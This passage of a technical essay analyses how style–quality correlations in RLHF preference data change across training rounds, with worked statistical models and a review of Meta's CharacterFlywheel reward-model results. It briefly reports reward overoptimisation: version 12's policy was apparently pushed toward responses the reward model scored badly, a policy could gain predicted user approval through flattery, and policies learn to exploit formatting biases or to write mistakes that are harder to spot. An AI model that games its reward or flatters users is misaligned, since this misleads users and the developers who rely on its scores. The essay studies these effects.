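If the differences between paired responses on two desirable features are jointly normal with mean zero, each response is better on one feature in 50% of pairs at zero correlation, 30% at 0.6 and only 14% at 0.9. A reward model trained on data with a correlation of 0.9 has few examples from which to learn how people trade one feature against the other, and a new policy may produce mostly pairs that require this trade-off.

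Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's graph can therefore remain correct after a change of policy even if the reward model fitted to it becomes inaccurate. The graph is more likely to need changing if the policy affects which users ask which questions. Users may bring harder questions to a more capable model, and in a conversation their next message depends on the model's last reply. Either effect would add an arrow from the policy to the prompts, so a new policy could change the mix of users and objectives as well as the responses. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would stop their objectives from influencing which prompts they judge, but Meta had annotators write their own prompts, as did Bai and colleagues.

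## How can style and quality become more or less correlated while annotators judge as before?

Give every response two numbers, a quality $Q$ and a style $S$, where $S$ could be its length or its amount of formatting. For a pair of responses A and B, let $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta S$ be A's lead over B on each. Suppose that annotators always choose by the same rule:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi(\Delta Q + 0.2\,\Delta S).$$

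Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It replaces the $\sigma$ of the Bradley–Terry model, which has a similar shape, because it makes the algebra below exact. All the numbers in this model are illustrative.

The style effect in this rule is 0.2. Between two equally good responses, the one with an extra unit of style wins 58% of the time, while a response with an extra unit of quality and equal style wins 84% of the time.

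### What an analyst sees without a measure of quality

Suppose $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta S$ are normally distributed across the dataset, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$. An analyst records the labels and each response's style, but not its quality, and fits $P(A \succ B) = \Phi(b\,\Delta S)$. The coefficient $b$ follows in three steps.

1. Choosing A with probability $\Phi(z)$ is the same as choosing A whenever $z + \varepsilon > 0$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. So the annotator prefers A when $\Delta Q + 0.2\,\Delta S + \varepsilon > 0$.
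2. Among pairs with a given $\Delta S$, the difference in quality has mean $\rho\,\Delta S$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$.
3. The whole sum therefore has mean $(0.2 + \rho)\,\Delta S$ and variance $(1 - \rho^2) + 1 = 2 - \rho^2$. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

$$b = \frac{0.2 + \rho}{\sqrt{2 - \rho^2}}.$$

| Style–quality correlation $\rho$ | Style coefficient $b$ | Pairs that the more stylish response wins |
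|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 65% |
| 0 | 0.14 | 54% |
| −0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.3 | −0.07 | 48% |

Annotators apply the same rule in both rounds, with a style effect of 0.2, but an analyst who compared a round where $\rho = 0.5$ with the next, where $\rho = -0.3$, would conclude that they had gone from liking style to slightly disliking it. Even at $\rho = 0$, the estimated style coefficient is below 0.2, because differences in quality that the analyst can't see act as extra noise in the choices.

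Recording quality solves the problem only if the record is accurate. With exact values of $\Delta Q$, the regression recovers the weights 1 and 0.2 unless the correlation is $\pm 1$. If a grader instead estimates $\Delta Q$ with an error whose variance equals that of $\Delta Q$, a regression that controls for the grades still gives a style coefficient of 0.41 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.04 at $\rho = -0.3$.

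A published result has a similar form. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They assume that annotators ignore style and that the gaps in score are small. Let $\mu_Q$ and $\mu_S$ be the chosen response's average lead over the rejected one in quality and in style. With one feature of each kind and variances of 1, their formula for the weight that training puts on style reduces to

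$$\theta_S = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_S - \rho\,\mu_Q}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

They conclude that this weight is "generically" nonzero whenever chosen responses lead in style on average or style correlates with quality, and that more comparisons from the same distribution won't remove it. But if annotators choose by quality alone and the differences are jointly normal, chosen responses lead in style only to the extent that style accompanies quality, so $\mu_S = \rho\,\mu_Q$ and the weight is zero. Correlation alone therefore misleads a model only if its measure of quality is missing or noisy, which is the more likely case for a reward model because it has to infer quality from text.

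For such a model, the coefficient that fits best in one round is wrong for the next, no matter how many comparisons the first round contains. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the more general point that reward model parameters estimated on the starting policy's responses are inconsistent estimates for the updated policy.

We start with a policy whose responses have independent quality and style, both normal with variance 1. In pairs of its responses, $\rho$ is 0. The differences in quality and style now each have variance 2, because both responses contribute to them, so the style coefficient starts at $0.2/\sqrt{1+2} \approx 0.12$.

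### A KL-regularised update on a linear reward

For a single prompt, the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty is equal to

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[r(a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof. The update multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales.

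Suppose the reward is linear, $r = w_Q Q + w_S S$. Multiplying the starting density by $e^{r/\beta}$ and completing the square gives

$$e^{-(Q^2+S^2)/2}\; e^{(w_Q Q + w_S S)/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac12 (Q - w_Q/\beta)^2}\; e^{-\frac12 (S - w_S/\beta)^2}.$$

Average quality rises to $w_Q/\beta$ and average style to $w_S/\beta$. The variances don't change, and quality and style remain independent. When annotators compare two responses from the new policy, the differences in quality and style have the same distribution as in the first round because the higher averages cancel, so $\rho$ is still 0 and the style coefficient is still 0.12.

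Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give the general version in *Reward Bias Substitution*. If the features start with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the reward has weights $c$, the updated policy has means $\Sigma c/\beta$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. They use it to construct examples and say it is not meant as an empirical model of RLHF.

In the general version, style can also drift without being rewarded. If quality and style start with a correlation of 0.5 and the reward depends only on quality, an update that raises average quality by 1 raises average style by 0.5. This drift doesn't require normal distributions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the average of any feature moves in proportion to its covariance with the exponentiated reward under the starting policy.

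PPO with a KL penalty optimizes toward the policy $\pi^*$, though real training may stop well short of it. The result for $\rho$ assumes that quality and style contribute separately to the reward. The exponential of a sum is a product, so independent features stay independent under any reward of the form $f(Q) + g(S)$, even if $f$ and $g$ are nonlinear. But adding an interaction term $\kappa Q S$ to the linear reward produces a correlation of $\kappa/\beta$, as long as this lies between −1 and 1. Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). At $\beta = 0.1$, an interaction of −0.03 brings $\rho$ to −0.3. A reward model could have a negative interaction if formatting raised its scores more for weak answers than for strong ones. Some interaction is likely because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out,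 real reward models aren't linear in any manageable set of features.

### Pairing the new policy with the old one

Now suppose each comparison pairs a response from the starting policy with one from its successor. The KL update used $w_Q = \beta$ and $w_S = \beta/2$, so the successor's average quality is higher by 1 and its average style by 0.5. The interface shows the two responses in random order.

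Subtracting the old response from the new one gives a quality difference with mean 1 and variance 2, and a style difference with mean 0.5 and variance 2. The two differences are independent. Random order flips the sign of both in half the pairs. This brings both means to zero but leaves squares and products as they were:

$$E[\Delta Q^2] = 2 + 1^2 = 3, \qquad E[\Delta S^2] = 2 + 0.5^2 = 2.25, \qquad E[\Delta Q\,\Delta S] = 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5,$$

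$$\rho = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3 \times 2.25}} \approx 0.19.$$

Within either policy, a stylish response is no better than a plain one. Style and quality are correlated because the more stylish response is more likely to come from the new policy, whose responses are better on average. The style coefficient nearly doubles, from 0.12 to about 0.23.

The style coefficient returns to 0.12 if the analyst knows which policy wrote each response and includes this in the regression, but a reward model normally receives only the text. Randomising the order of the responses still helps by stopping a preference for the left-hand response from favouring one policy, but it doesn't change the correlation between style and quality.

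The size and sign of the correlation depend on how the two policies differ. With a gap of 2 in quality and 1 in style, which might occur if the older policy were several rounds behind, $\rho$ rises to 0.47. If the new policy were better by 1 but plainer by 0.5, $\rho$ would be −0.19. Two policies with the same average style produce no correlation, however much they differ in quality. Meta used two model variants for each Llama 2 comparison, which could have produced a correlation if the variants differed on average in both style and quality. A public dataset that pools the output of strong and weak models could have a larger one.

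### Training on the best of ten

Now suppose the developer updates the policy by best-of-$K$ selection, with $K = 10$, and the reward model scores each response by $Q + S$, which gives style five times the weight the annotators give it.

It helps to replace quality and style with their sum and difference:

$$T = \frac{Q+S}{\sqrt2}, \qquad D = \frac{Q-S}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both are standard normal and independent. The reward model ranks the responses by $T$ alone, so the winner's $T$ is the largest of ten standard normal draws, which has mean 1.54 and variance 0.34. Selection ignores $D$, whose variance remains 1. Converting back gives

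$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \mathrm{Var}(S) = \frac{0.34 + 1}{2} = 0.67, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(Q,S) = \frac{0.34 - 1}{2} = -0.33, \qquad \rho \approx -0.49.$$

A response can win by being good or by being stylish, so a winner of modest quality usually has a lot of style. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (2021) illustrates it with a school that admits students on a composite of test scores, grades and sports. Even if grades and sports are unrelated among applicants, admitted students with low grades tend to be good at sports, because otherwise the school would have rejected them. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) proves more generally that if two yes-or-no causes both raise the probability of selection and their effects add up, the association between them is more negative, or less positive, among the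 selected cases than among all cases.

Stronger selection makes the correlation $\rho$ more negative. It is −0.19 for the best of 2, −0.34 for the best of 4 and −0.69 for the best of 100. A more accurate reward model weakens the correlation but doesn't remove it. If the reward model weighted style exactly as the annotators do, scoring by $Q + 0.2S$, the correlation for the best of 10 would still be −0.21. Only a reward model that ignored style would leave $\rho$ at zero.

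If the policy reproduces the full distribution of selected responses, pairs from the new policy also have $\rho \approx -0.49$. The style coefficient is then about −0.2, so the more stylish response usually loses, even though annotators would still choose it over an equally good plain one. But fine-tuning may raise average style and quality while leaving the variation around those averages much as before, in which case $\rho$ would stay closer to zero.

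Training on the best samples from several versions together, as Meta later did with Llama 2, could instead raise the correlation between style and quality if the newer samples were both better and more stylish. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), on the choice of proxy metrics, describes both effects in one dataset. Its selection rule favoured candidates that were high on two quantities, which should weaken their association among the 20 selected candidates. Pooling those 20 with the 49 candidates chosen in advance has the opposite effect, because the two groups differ on both quantities.

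The choice of pairs can reverse the sign of $\rho$. After best-of-10 selection, the new policy's average quality and style are each about 1.09 higher than the old policy's. If annotators compare the new policy's responses with the old policy's, these gaps outweigh the negative correlation within the new policy, and $\rho$ is +0.30. If they compare two responses from the new policy, $\rho$ is −0.49. Two teams with the same policy and equally consistent annotators could therefore find opposite signs for the style coefficient only because they paired the responses differently.

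Best-of-K selection and the KL update both raise the probability of high-scoring responses, but only best-of-K selection creates a correlation between style and quality. The KL update multiplies a response's probability by one factor for quality and another for style, so extra quality raises the probability by the same proportion whatever the style. Best-of-10 selection can multiply a response's probability by at most ten, and a very stylish response is already close to that limit, so extra quality raises its probability only a little more.

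The two methods can raise average reward by similar amounts, so a developer who tracks only that average could easily miss that they produce different correlations. Best-of-10 selection moves the policy a KL divergence of $\log 10 - 0.9 \approx 1.4$ from its starting point and raises the average of $T$ by about 1.5. A KL update of the same size raises it by about 1.7. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared the methods on 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, using a fixed "gold" reward to stand in for human judgement. The gold reward rose along the same type of curve under both methods as the number of training comparisons increased.

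### When nearly every response has the style

Some styles, such as a closing offer of further help, are either present or absent. If a share $p$ of the policy's responses have the style, two independent responses differ in it with probability $2p(1-p)$. Only pairs that differ in the style give direct evidence of how annotators react to it.

Suppose again that the style adds 0.2 and that quality varies independently with variance 1. When only one response has the style, it wins $\Phi(0.2/\sqrt3) = 54.6\%$ of the time. A developer who collects 10,000 comparisons would get:

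| Responses with the style | Pairs that differ in it | 95% margin of error on its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 90% | 1,800 | ±2.3 points |
| 99% | 198 | ±7 points |
| 99.9% | 20 | ±22 points |

The true advantage is 4.6 points, so at 99% the developer can't tell whether annotators like or dislike the style. The developer would need about 23,000 comparisons to have an even chance of ruling out indifference. For a graded style such as length, the margin of error is inversely proportional to the spread of $\Delta S$. If the spread falls to a tenth, the developer needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same precision.

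The few remaining pairs may also be unusual. A policy that almost always writes lists might leave them out mainly when it refuses a request or answers in one word. The coefficient would then reflect what annotators think of refusals and one-word answers.

A reward model's mistake about a universal style is also hard to notice. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, measure reliance on style by the average squared contribution of style to the score gap between two responses. For a single style feature, this is the squared weight multiplied by the average of $\Delta S^2$. If responses hardly differ in style, the measure is close to zero even when the weight is large and wrong. The error starts to matter once a later policy varies the style again.

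The KL update can change the spread of a style that is either present or absent, because such a style has an upper limit. The spread didn't change in the earlier result because that assumed a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so the whole distribution could move upwards. If the reward model adds $w_S$ when the style is present, the KL update multiplies the odds that a response has the style by $e^{w_S/\beta}$.

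A slight preference among annotators can then determine the style of almost every response. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer the version with a list when two responses are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(55/45) \approx 0.2$. If half the starting policy's responses have lists, the optimal policy uses them in 88% of responses at $\beta = 0.1$ and in 98% at $\beta = 0.05$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proves a similar result for two possible outcomes and concludes that both RLHF and DPO vastly over-represent the majority's preference.

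With smaller updates, the evidence about the effect of style can improve before it declines. Suppose a policy starts with lists in 20% of its responses, and each round triples the odds of a list. The share of responses with lists rises to 43%, 69%, 87% and then 95%. The share of pairs in which only one response has a list rises from 32% to 49%, then falls to 43%, 22% and 9%. In this example, the second round is the best time to measure the style effect.

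### How much variety does training remove?

Real policies tend to become less varied during post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, a family of language models with public weights and training data. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. Their main measure of variety was the average distance in meaning between responses to the same prompt, measured with a separate language model.

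The table gives the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. "Think" models learned from long reasoning traces, and "Instruct" models learned from a broader mixture of examples.

| Models | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training causes only part of the loss of variety. In the Think models, imitation of two teacher models had removed most of the variety before DPO began. DPO removed much more from the Instruct models, which had more variety left. The reinforcement-learning stage used rewards that a program can check, so it does not test RLHF. When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, 93% of the variety remained.

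Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss came from removing wrong answers and how much from narrowing among correct ones. When they counted only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained in a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained in one programming test. In creative writing, the trained models lost 63% of their variety, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

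Other work suggests that fine-tuning tends to make a model's responses less varied, but doesn't always. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which responses converged on narrow styles or meanings during reward optimisation. It argues that this follows from the goal of maximising expected reward, and that the usual remedies, such as a stronger KL penalty, don't fully explain or prevent it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF with PPO reduced variety in summaries, both for a single prompt and across prompts. In its own experiments, which used supervised fine-tuning, some models' outputs were more varied than the text they were meant to match.

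These measurements mostly concern meaning, and style can behave differently. In Olmo 3, variety in word choice stayed level or rose while variety in meaning fell. On one set of story prompts, the Think models' score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The reinforcement-learning stage then made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks. None of these measures counts lists, emoji or differences in length, so we can't use them to tell how close any real policy is to the point where a style effect becomes impossible to estimate.

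If content does converge faster than style, near-ties become more common, which raises the style coefficient as well as the average style effect. Suppose quality and style are uncorrelated, and the variance of $\Delta Q$ falls from 2 to 0.2 while style varies as much as before. The coefficient then rises from $0.2/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.12$ to $0.2/\sqrt{1.2} \approx 0.18$.

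## What has been measured across rounds?

Few developers publish figures for each round, so it is hard to check how closely real data match these examples. The most detailed record is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a chat model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven versions before the product's launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. Meta wanted to keep people chatting, so annotators chose the more engaging of two responses.

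The team retrained its reward model as new comparisons arrived, then used it to select training examples and guide reinforcement learning. Annotators either read an existing conversation and judged alternatives for its last response (static chats), or talked to a character and compared two responses at each turn (interactive chats).

These comparisons were only partly on-policy. Some responses came from a pool of policies, and others came from prompting a model to rewrite a response. The team also filtered the pairs by criteria such as differences in length and emoji count, to stop the reward model from relying on these features. This filtering probably makes the data less informative about how annotators react to length and emoji.

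### Reward models on later batches

Nie and colleagues tested four reward models on four batches of comparisons. Each model had trained on all the data up to and including the month in its row. The cells give accuracy in percent, for static chats and then for interactive chats:

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
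| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

Meta could have run this test on Llama 2's batches, but it didn't publish any such result. On static chats, the September model predicted which response annotators would choose with 72.5% accuracy on its own batch and 57.2% on October's, where guessing gives 50%. On interactive chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, so within a month it was barely better than guessing.

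Harder comparisons can't explain these drops if the test sets were properly held out. On December's static chats, the September model scored 57.5% and the December model scored 74.2%, so the labels were predictable for a model trained on similar data.

Each batch seems to have contained something new. The September model did no worse on December's batch than on October's, though its accuracy should have kept falling if small changes in the policy were adding up. A single large change after September doesn't explain the results either, because the October model did just as poorly on November's batch. Meta released one new version between each batch and the next, but the prompts and the product changed over the same months. For example, version 10, which came out between the September and October batches, could add an image to a conversation on its own.

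### Do the labels conflict?

By December, one reward model predicted the labels of all four batches about equally well. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that the batches are compatible, which they attribute to changing the annotation guidelines as little as possible. The December model was also slightly better on September's comparisons than the September model had been. This favours an input shift over a change in preferences, because if annotators had reversed their judgements on similar pairs, the old and new labels would have conflicted and the model's accuracy should have fallen on at least one batch.

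A reward model's good fit across batches is limited evidence that preferences stayed the same, because its input also includes the character's description and the conversation so far. Suppose annotators liked a playful tone in September but had tired of it by December, when the conversations were about different topics. A large reward model could fit both batches by rewarding playfulness on September's topics and penalising it on December's, even though preferences had changed. A good fit only rules out conflicting labels on pairs that the model can't distinguish.

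Accuracy also doesn't show whether the style–quality correlation changed or the annotators' rule did. In the normal model of the previous section, the more stylish response wins 65% of the time when the correlation is 0.5 and 50% of the time when it is −0.2. A reward model that judged only by style would drop from 65% accuracy to chance, although annotators followed the same rule throughout. Its accuracy would fall as much if the correlation stayed at 0.5 and annotators came to dislike style strongly enough. The figures for interactive chats resemble both cases. Meta's filter makes length and emoji less likely causes, but tone and stock phrases could still be responsible.

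Reward models can also fail on new data because they give each response a single score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that such a model depends on the policy that generated its training data, even with unlimited comparisons. For example, suppose people choose response X over Z 90% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time, but choose Y over X 55% of the time. If round 1 contains only comparisons with Z, the Bradley–Terry scores imply that X beats Y 86% of the time. When round 2 compares X with Y directly, the model wrongly scores X higher, even though annotators' preferences haven't changed. The paper therefore predicts that reward models will need complete relearning at each iteration. At Meta, however, a model with a single score per response fitted all four batches, so the single-score form is probably not the main explanation.

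### How reliable is the batch table?

Nie and colleagues don't say how they held out the test comparisons in each batch. They say they kept evaluation traffic separate from training traffic, but in a passage about the prompts they used to compare versions. If they split the comparisons at random, turns from the same interactive conversation could be in both the training and test data, which would inflate a model's accuracy on batches it had trained on.

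Another of their experiments gives some reason to suspect a leak. They asked three annotators to judge each of a set of pairs from user traffic, then divided the data into training and test sets. At best, training raised accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% on a randomly chosen annotator's labels, and from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. In the batch table, by contrast, adding a month's comparisons raised accuracy on that month's test data by 12 to 17 points. A leak would produce this contrast, but the contrast isn't proof of one, because the datasets differ, possibly greatly in size.

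Overlap of this kind wouldn't affect a model's score on a batch collected after its training data, so the safest finding in the table is that reward models predicted the next month's labels with only 56 to 62% accuracy on static chats and 50 to 55% on interactive ones. How far their accuracy had fallen is less certain. Nie and colleagues also don't give the number of test comparisons. If each batch had 1,000, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points, and most of the later interactive scores would be indistinguishable from guessing.

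### Predicted and actual wins before launch

A reward model can also predict how often a new version will beat the old one. Its win rate is the share of prompts on which it scores the new version's response higher. Before launch, Meta asked annotators to compare successive versions as well:

| New version | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | V6 | V7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model win rate | 53.6% | 56.5% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 56.2% | 56.5% |
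| Human win rate | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 52.5% |

The reward model favoured every new version by more than people did. On average, it put the new version 6.3 points above an even split, while annotators put it 1.3 points above.

Part of this gap comes from how the two rates are calculated. If a new response is slightly better every time, a perfect reward model will score it higher every time, while inconsistent annotators might choose it 55% of the time. In the normal model, a perfect reward model that matches 65% of individual labels exaggerates a small lead by a factor of about 2.2. Meta's reward model exaggerated the lead by a factor of almost five. The rest of the gap could come from errors in the reward model, from different prompts in the two tests, or from chance, which can't be ruled out because the human win rates come without margins of error.

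Bai and colleagues found something similar in 2022. Their policies improved during training, but the ratings implied by annotators' choices did not match the reward model's predictions. The researchers attributed much of the mismatch to a shift in the distribution of responses.

### The failure of version 12

After launch, Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. One measure was engagement depth, the average amount of activity among people who used the product at all. Another was engagement breadth, the average share of the test period in which users were active. The table gives the reward model's win rates, the change in depth and three features of style:

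| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in depth | Responses with emoji | Responses with lists | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | +3.5% | 22.7% | 1.2% | 67.8 |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.4% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 55.2 |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +3.8% | 20.2% | 6.0% | 45.2 |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 50.8 |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% | 16.7% | 9.9% | 50.2 |
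| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% | – | – | 42.7 |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% | – | 13.2% | 40.6 |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% | – | 13.2% | 44.8 |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but did worst with users. Depth fell by 2.9% (margin of error 2.7 points), and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They took the gap between the two win rates as a warning sign. Their main text describes the win rates as results on two kinds of traffic, but a figure caption describes two reward models trained on different traffic, so it is unclear whether the gap is between one model's scores on two sets of prompts or between the scores of two models.

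The episode is a plausible case of overoptimisation, but Meta published no human comparisons for versions after V7. Annotators might also have preferred V12's responses, which the reward model scored higher. In that case, the problem would have been that what annotators found engaging poorly predicted what kept users chatting.

V12's training may also have differed by using models of user reactions directly in reinforcement learning, since Nie and colleagues cite its failure as a reason to stop doing so. These models predict signals such as a thumbs-up. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a policy could get a higher predicted reaction through flattery.

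Meta also trained a reward model that takes both responses as input together. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, this type should depend less on the policy that generated the data. On user traffic, it favoured V12 in 66.8% of cases, so changing the form of the reward model was not enough to reveal the problem.

After V12, the team adopted an upper limit of 65% for reward-model win rates, with 60% as the ideal. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, but their results show a win rate of 68.1% for V14 on user traffic. V11 was also above the limit, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth of any version, at 8.8%. V12 was more unusual in the gap between its two win rates, which was 27 points; no other version had a gap above 11 points. Meta's data include only one clear failure, which is too few to establish a safe limit for the win rate or the gap.

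### Emoji and the conversation so far

Nie and colleagues also report that emoji use spiked at V11 and V12, and that they then changed the annotation guidelines and the training data. Their results table doesn't show the spike. Emoji appeared in 15.9% and 16.7% of responses from these versions, less than in V10 or in any version from V1 to V8, and the table has no figures after V12. The number of emoji per response may have risen while the share of responses with emoji stayed level, or the text may refer to a different set of prompts. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the reported spike is weak evidence about what went wrong.

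A separate experiment on emoji is more informative. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emoji directly. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the policy's tendency to copy the style of earlier turns in a conversation. Earlier versions of the policy wrote many of those turns, so one policy's style can reach the next through the prompts, even if no one rewards it. The experiment doesn't rule out an indirect effect of the reward model. If emoji often accompany a warm tone and the reward model scores warmth highly, training will increase both.

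The team also measured the effect of fresh prompts. It ran reinforcement learning twice from the same model, once with prompts from the latest version's traffic and once with prompts from earlier versions. The fresh prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. This supports training the policy on recent prompts, but the team didn't test whether annotators' comparisons had gone out of date.

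### Earlier datasets with separate rounds

HH-RLHF keeps the data from its three stages of collection separate. The accuracy of the project's final reward model fell from 74% on the first stage to 67% on the last. If the reward model was equally good at all three stages and every pair within a stage had the same gap in reward, then under the Bradley–Terry formula that gap would have shrunk by about a third, from about 1.05 points in the first stage to 0.71 in the last.

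Meta's December model shows no such decline across its four batches. The collection method may be responsible, since rewriting prompts and using a pool of different policies can keep the two responses in a pair distinct even as the main policy becomes more consistent. Bai and colleagues also used several policies at once in their last stage, partly because they worried that reinforcement learning was making responses less varied. As the previous section showed, pairing different policies can create a style–quality correlation, so the last stage of HH-RLHF may differ from the first in both how varied the responses are and how strongly style correlates with quality.

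OpenAI's public summary dataset also includes the batch for each comparison and the policy that wrote each summary. Stiennon and colleagues report how the dataset grew from one reward model to the next, but not how the relation between length and preference changed. Both datasets date from before 2023, and neither comes with a published style coefficient for each round.

### Does length keep growing?

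Response length has the longest record of any style feature. Llama 2's responses grew longer overall, with a dip around the fifth batch. Touvron and colleagues report that the average prompt had about 46 tokens during the dip, up from 20 in the third batch. Annotators were probably setting different tasks then, so the dip may not reflect a change in how the policy wrote.

A change in the mix of tasks can change the average response length even if the policy stays the same. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that responses in the preference data for Meta's Llama 3 average 271 tokens for general English, 463 for coding, and 130 for reasoning and tool use. If ten percentage points of the data shifted from general English to coding, the overall average would rise by 19 tokens. The published averages cover the whole project, so they don't show whether length grew from round to round.

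Experiments with a fixed reward model rule out changes in the annotators. Lang and colleagues cite an older example in which average response length rose from 278 to 637 after a single stage of PPO. They give the first number in characters and the second in tokens, probably by mistake, so the size of the increase is uncertain. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which used a reward model in place of annotators, reports that training policies over several iterations amplified the tendency towards long responses.

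*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) made a more controlled comparison, between repeated and one-off DPO training. Both used the same number of queries to a reward model trained on data with added bias towards bold type and lists. Repeated training produced a stronger formatting bias, because each new set of responses gave the policy another chance to exploit the reward model's bias. The reward model stayed fixed, so changing preferences did not cause the difference.

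CharacterFlywheel shows that responses don't inevitably get longer over many rounds. Their average length rose from 52 tokens at V1 to 68 at V8, then fell to 45 by V15. The product was made for casual chat, and the team filtered comparisons by length and penalized long responses. Responses became more formatted even as they got shorter, with lists appearing in 1.2% of them at V8 and 13.2% at V15.

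As with Llama 2, none of these averages measures the correlation between style and quality. A policy could double the length of every response without changing that correlation. Meta compared the style of chosen and rejected responses during CharacterFlywheel but published no figures from those comparisons.

### Style in public votes

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) followed votes on pairs of unchanged models for more than a year on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare and vote on responses from two language models. In 2024, voters who chose one of the two answers picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the year as at the start. Votes that both answers were bad became more common.

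The stable choices suggest that some preferences last for at least a year when the models stay the same, but they don't show that style kept the same influence. If the stronger model was also better formatted, voters could have come to care less about formatting and more about content without changing how often that model won.

Estimating the influence of style requires its own term in the model of votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) includes one and fits it separately to each stage of its data. In simplified form, the model is

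$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma \cdot z\big),$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the ratings of the two language models, $z$ describes how their answers differ in style, and $\gamma$ contains the style coefficients. There are four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. The analysis leaves out answers that used web search, because search results and citations change their style.

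The ratings account for average differences in quality between models, which removes the correlation that arises from pairing a strong, stylish model with a weak, plain one. They don't account for differences between answers from the same model, so $\gamma$ can change between stages even if voters' reaction to formatting doesn't.

*RSI Arena* comes closest to a round-by-round estimate, but the style coefficients $\gamma$ don't isolate the effect of style. No published study appears to have fitted the same causal graph to successive rounds of preference data with separate measures of style and quality. The evidence shows that reward models can lose accuracy quickly and that average style changes between versions, but how much the correlation between style and quality changes in practice hasn't been measured.

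## Do the annotators' judgements change as well?

The labelling rule may change between rounds, although the calculations so far have mostly treated it as fixed. Developers rewrite their instructions and hire new annotators, policies can learn to write mistakes that are harder to spot, and annotators get used to the outputs they read.

### New instructions and new annotators

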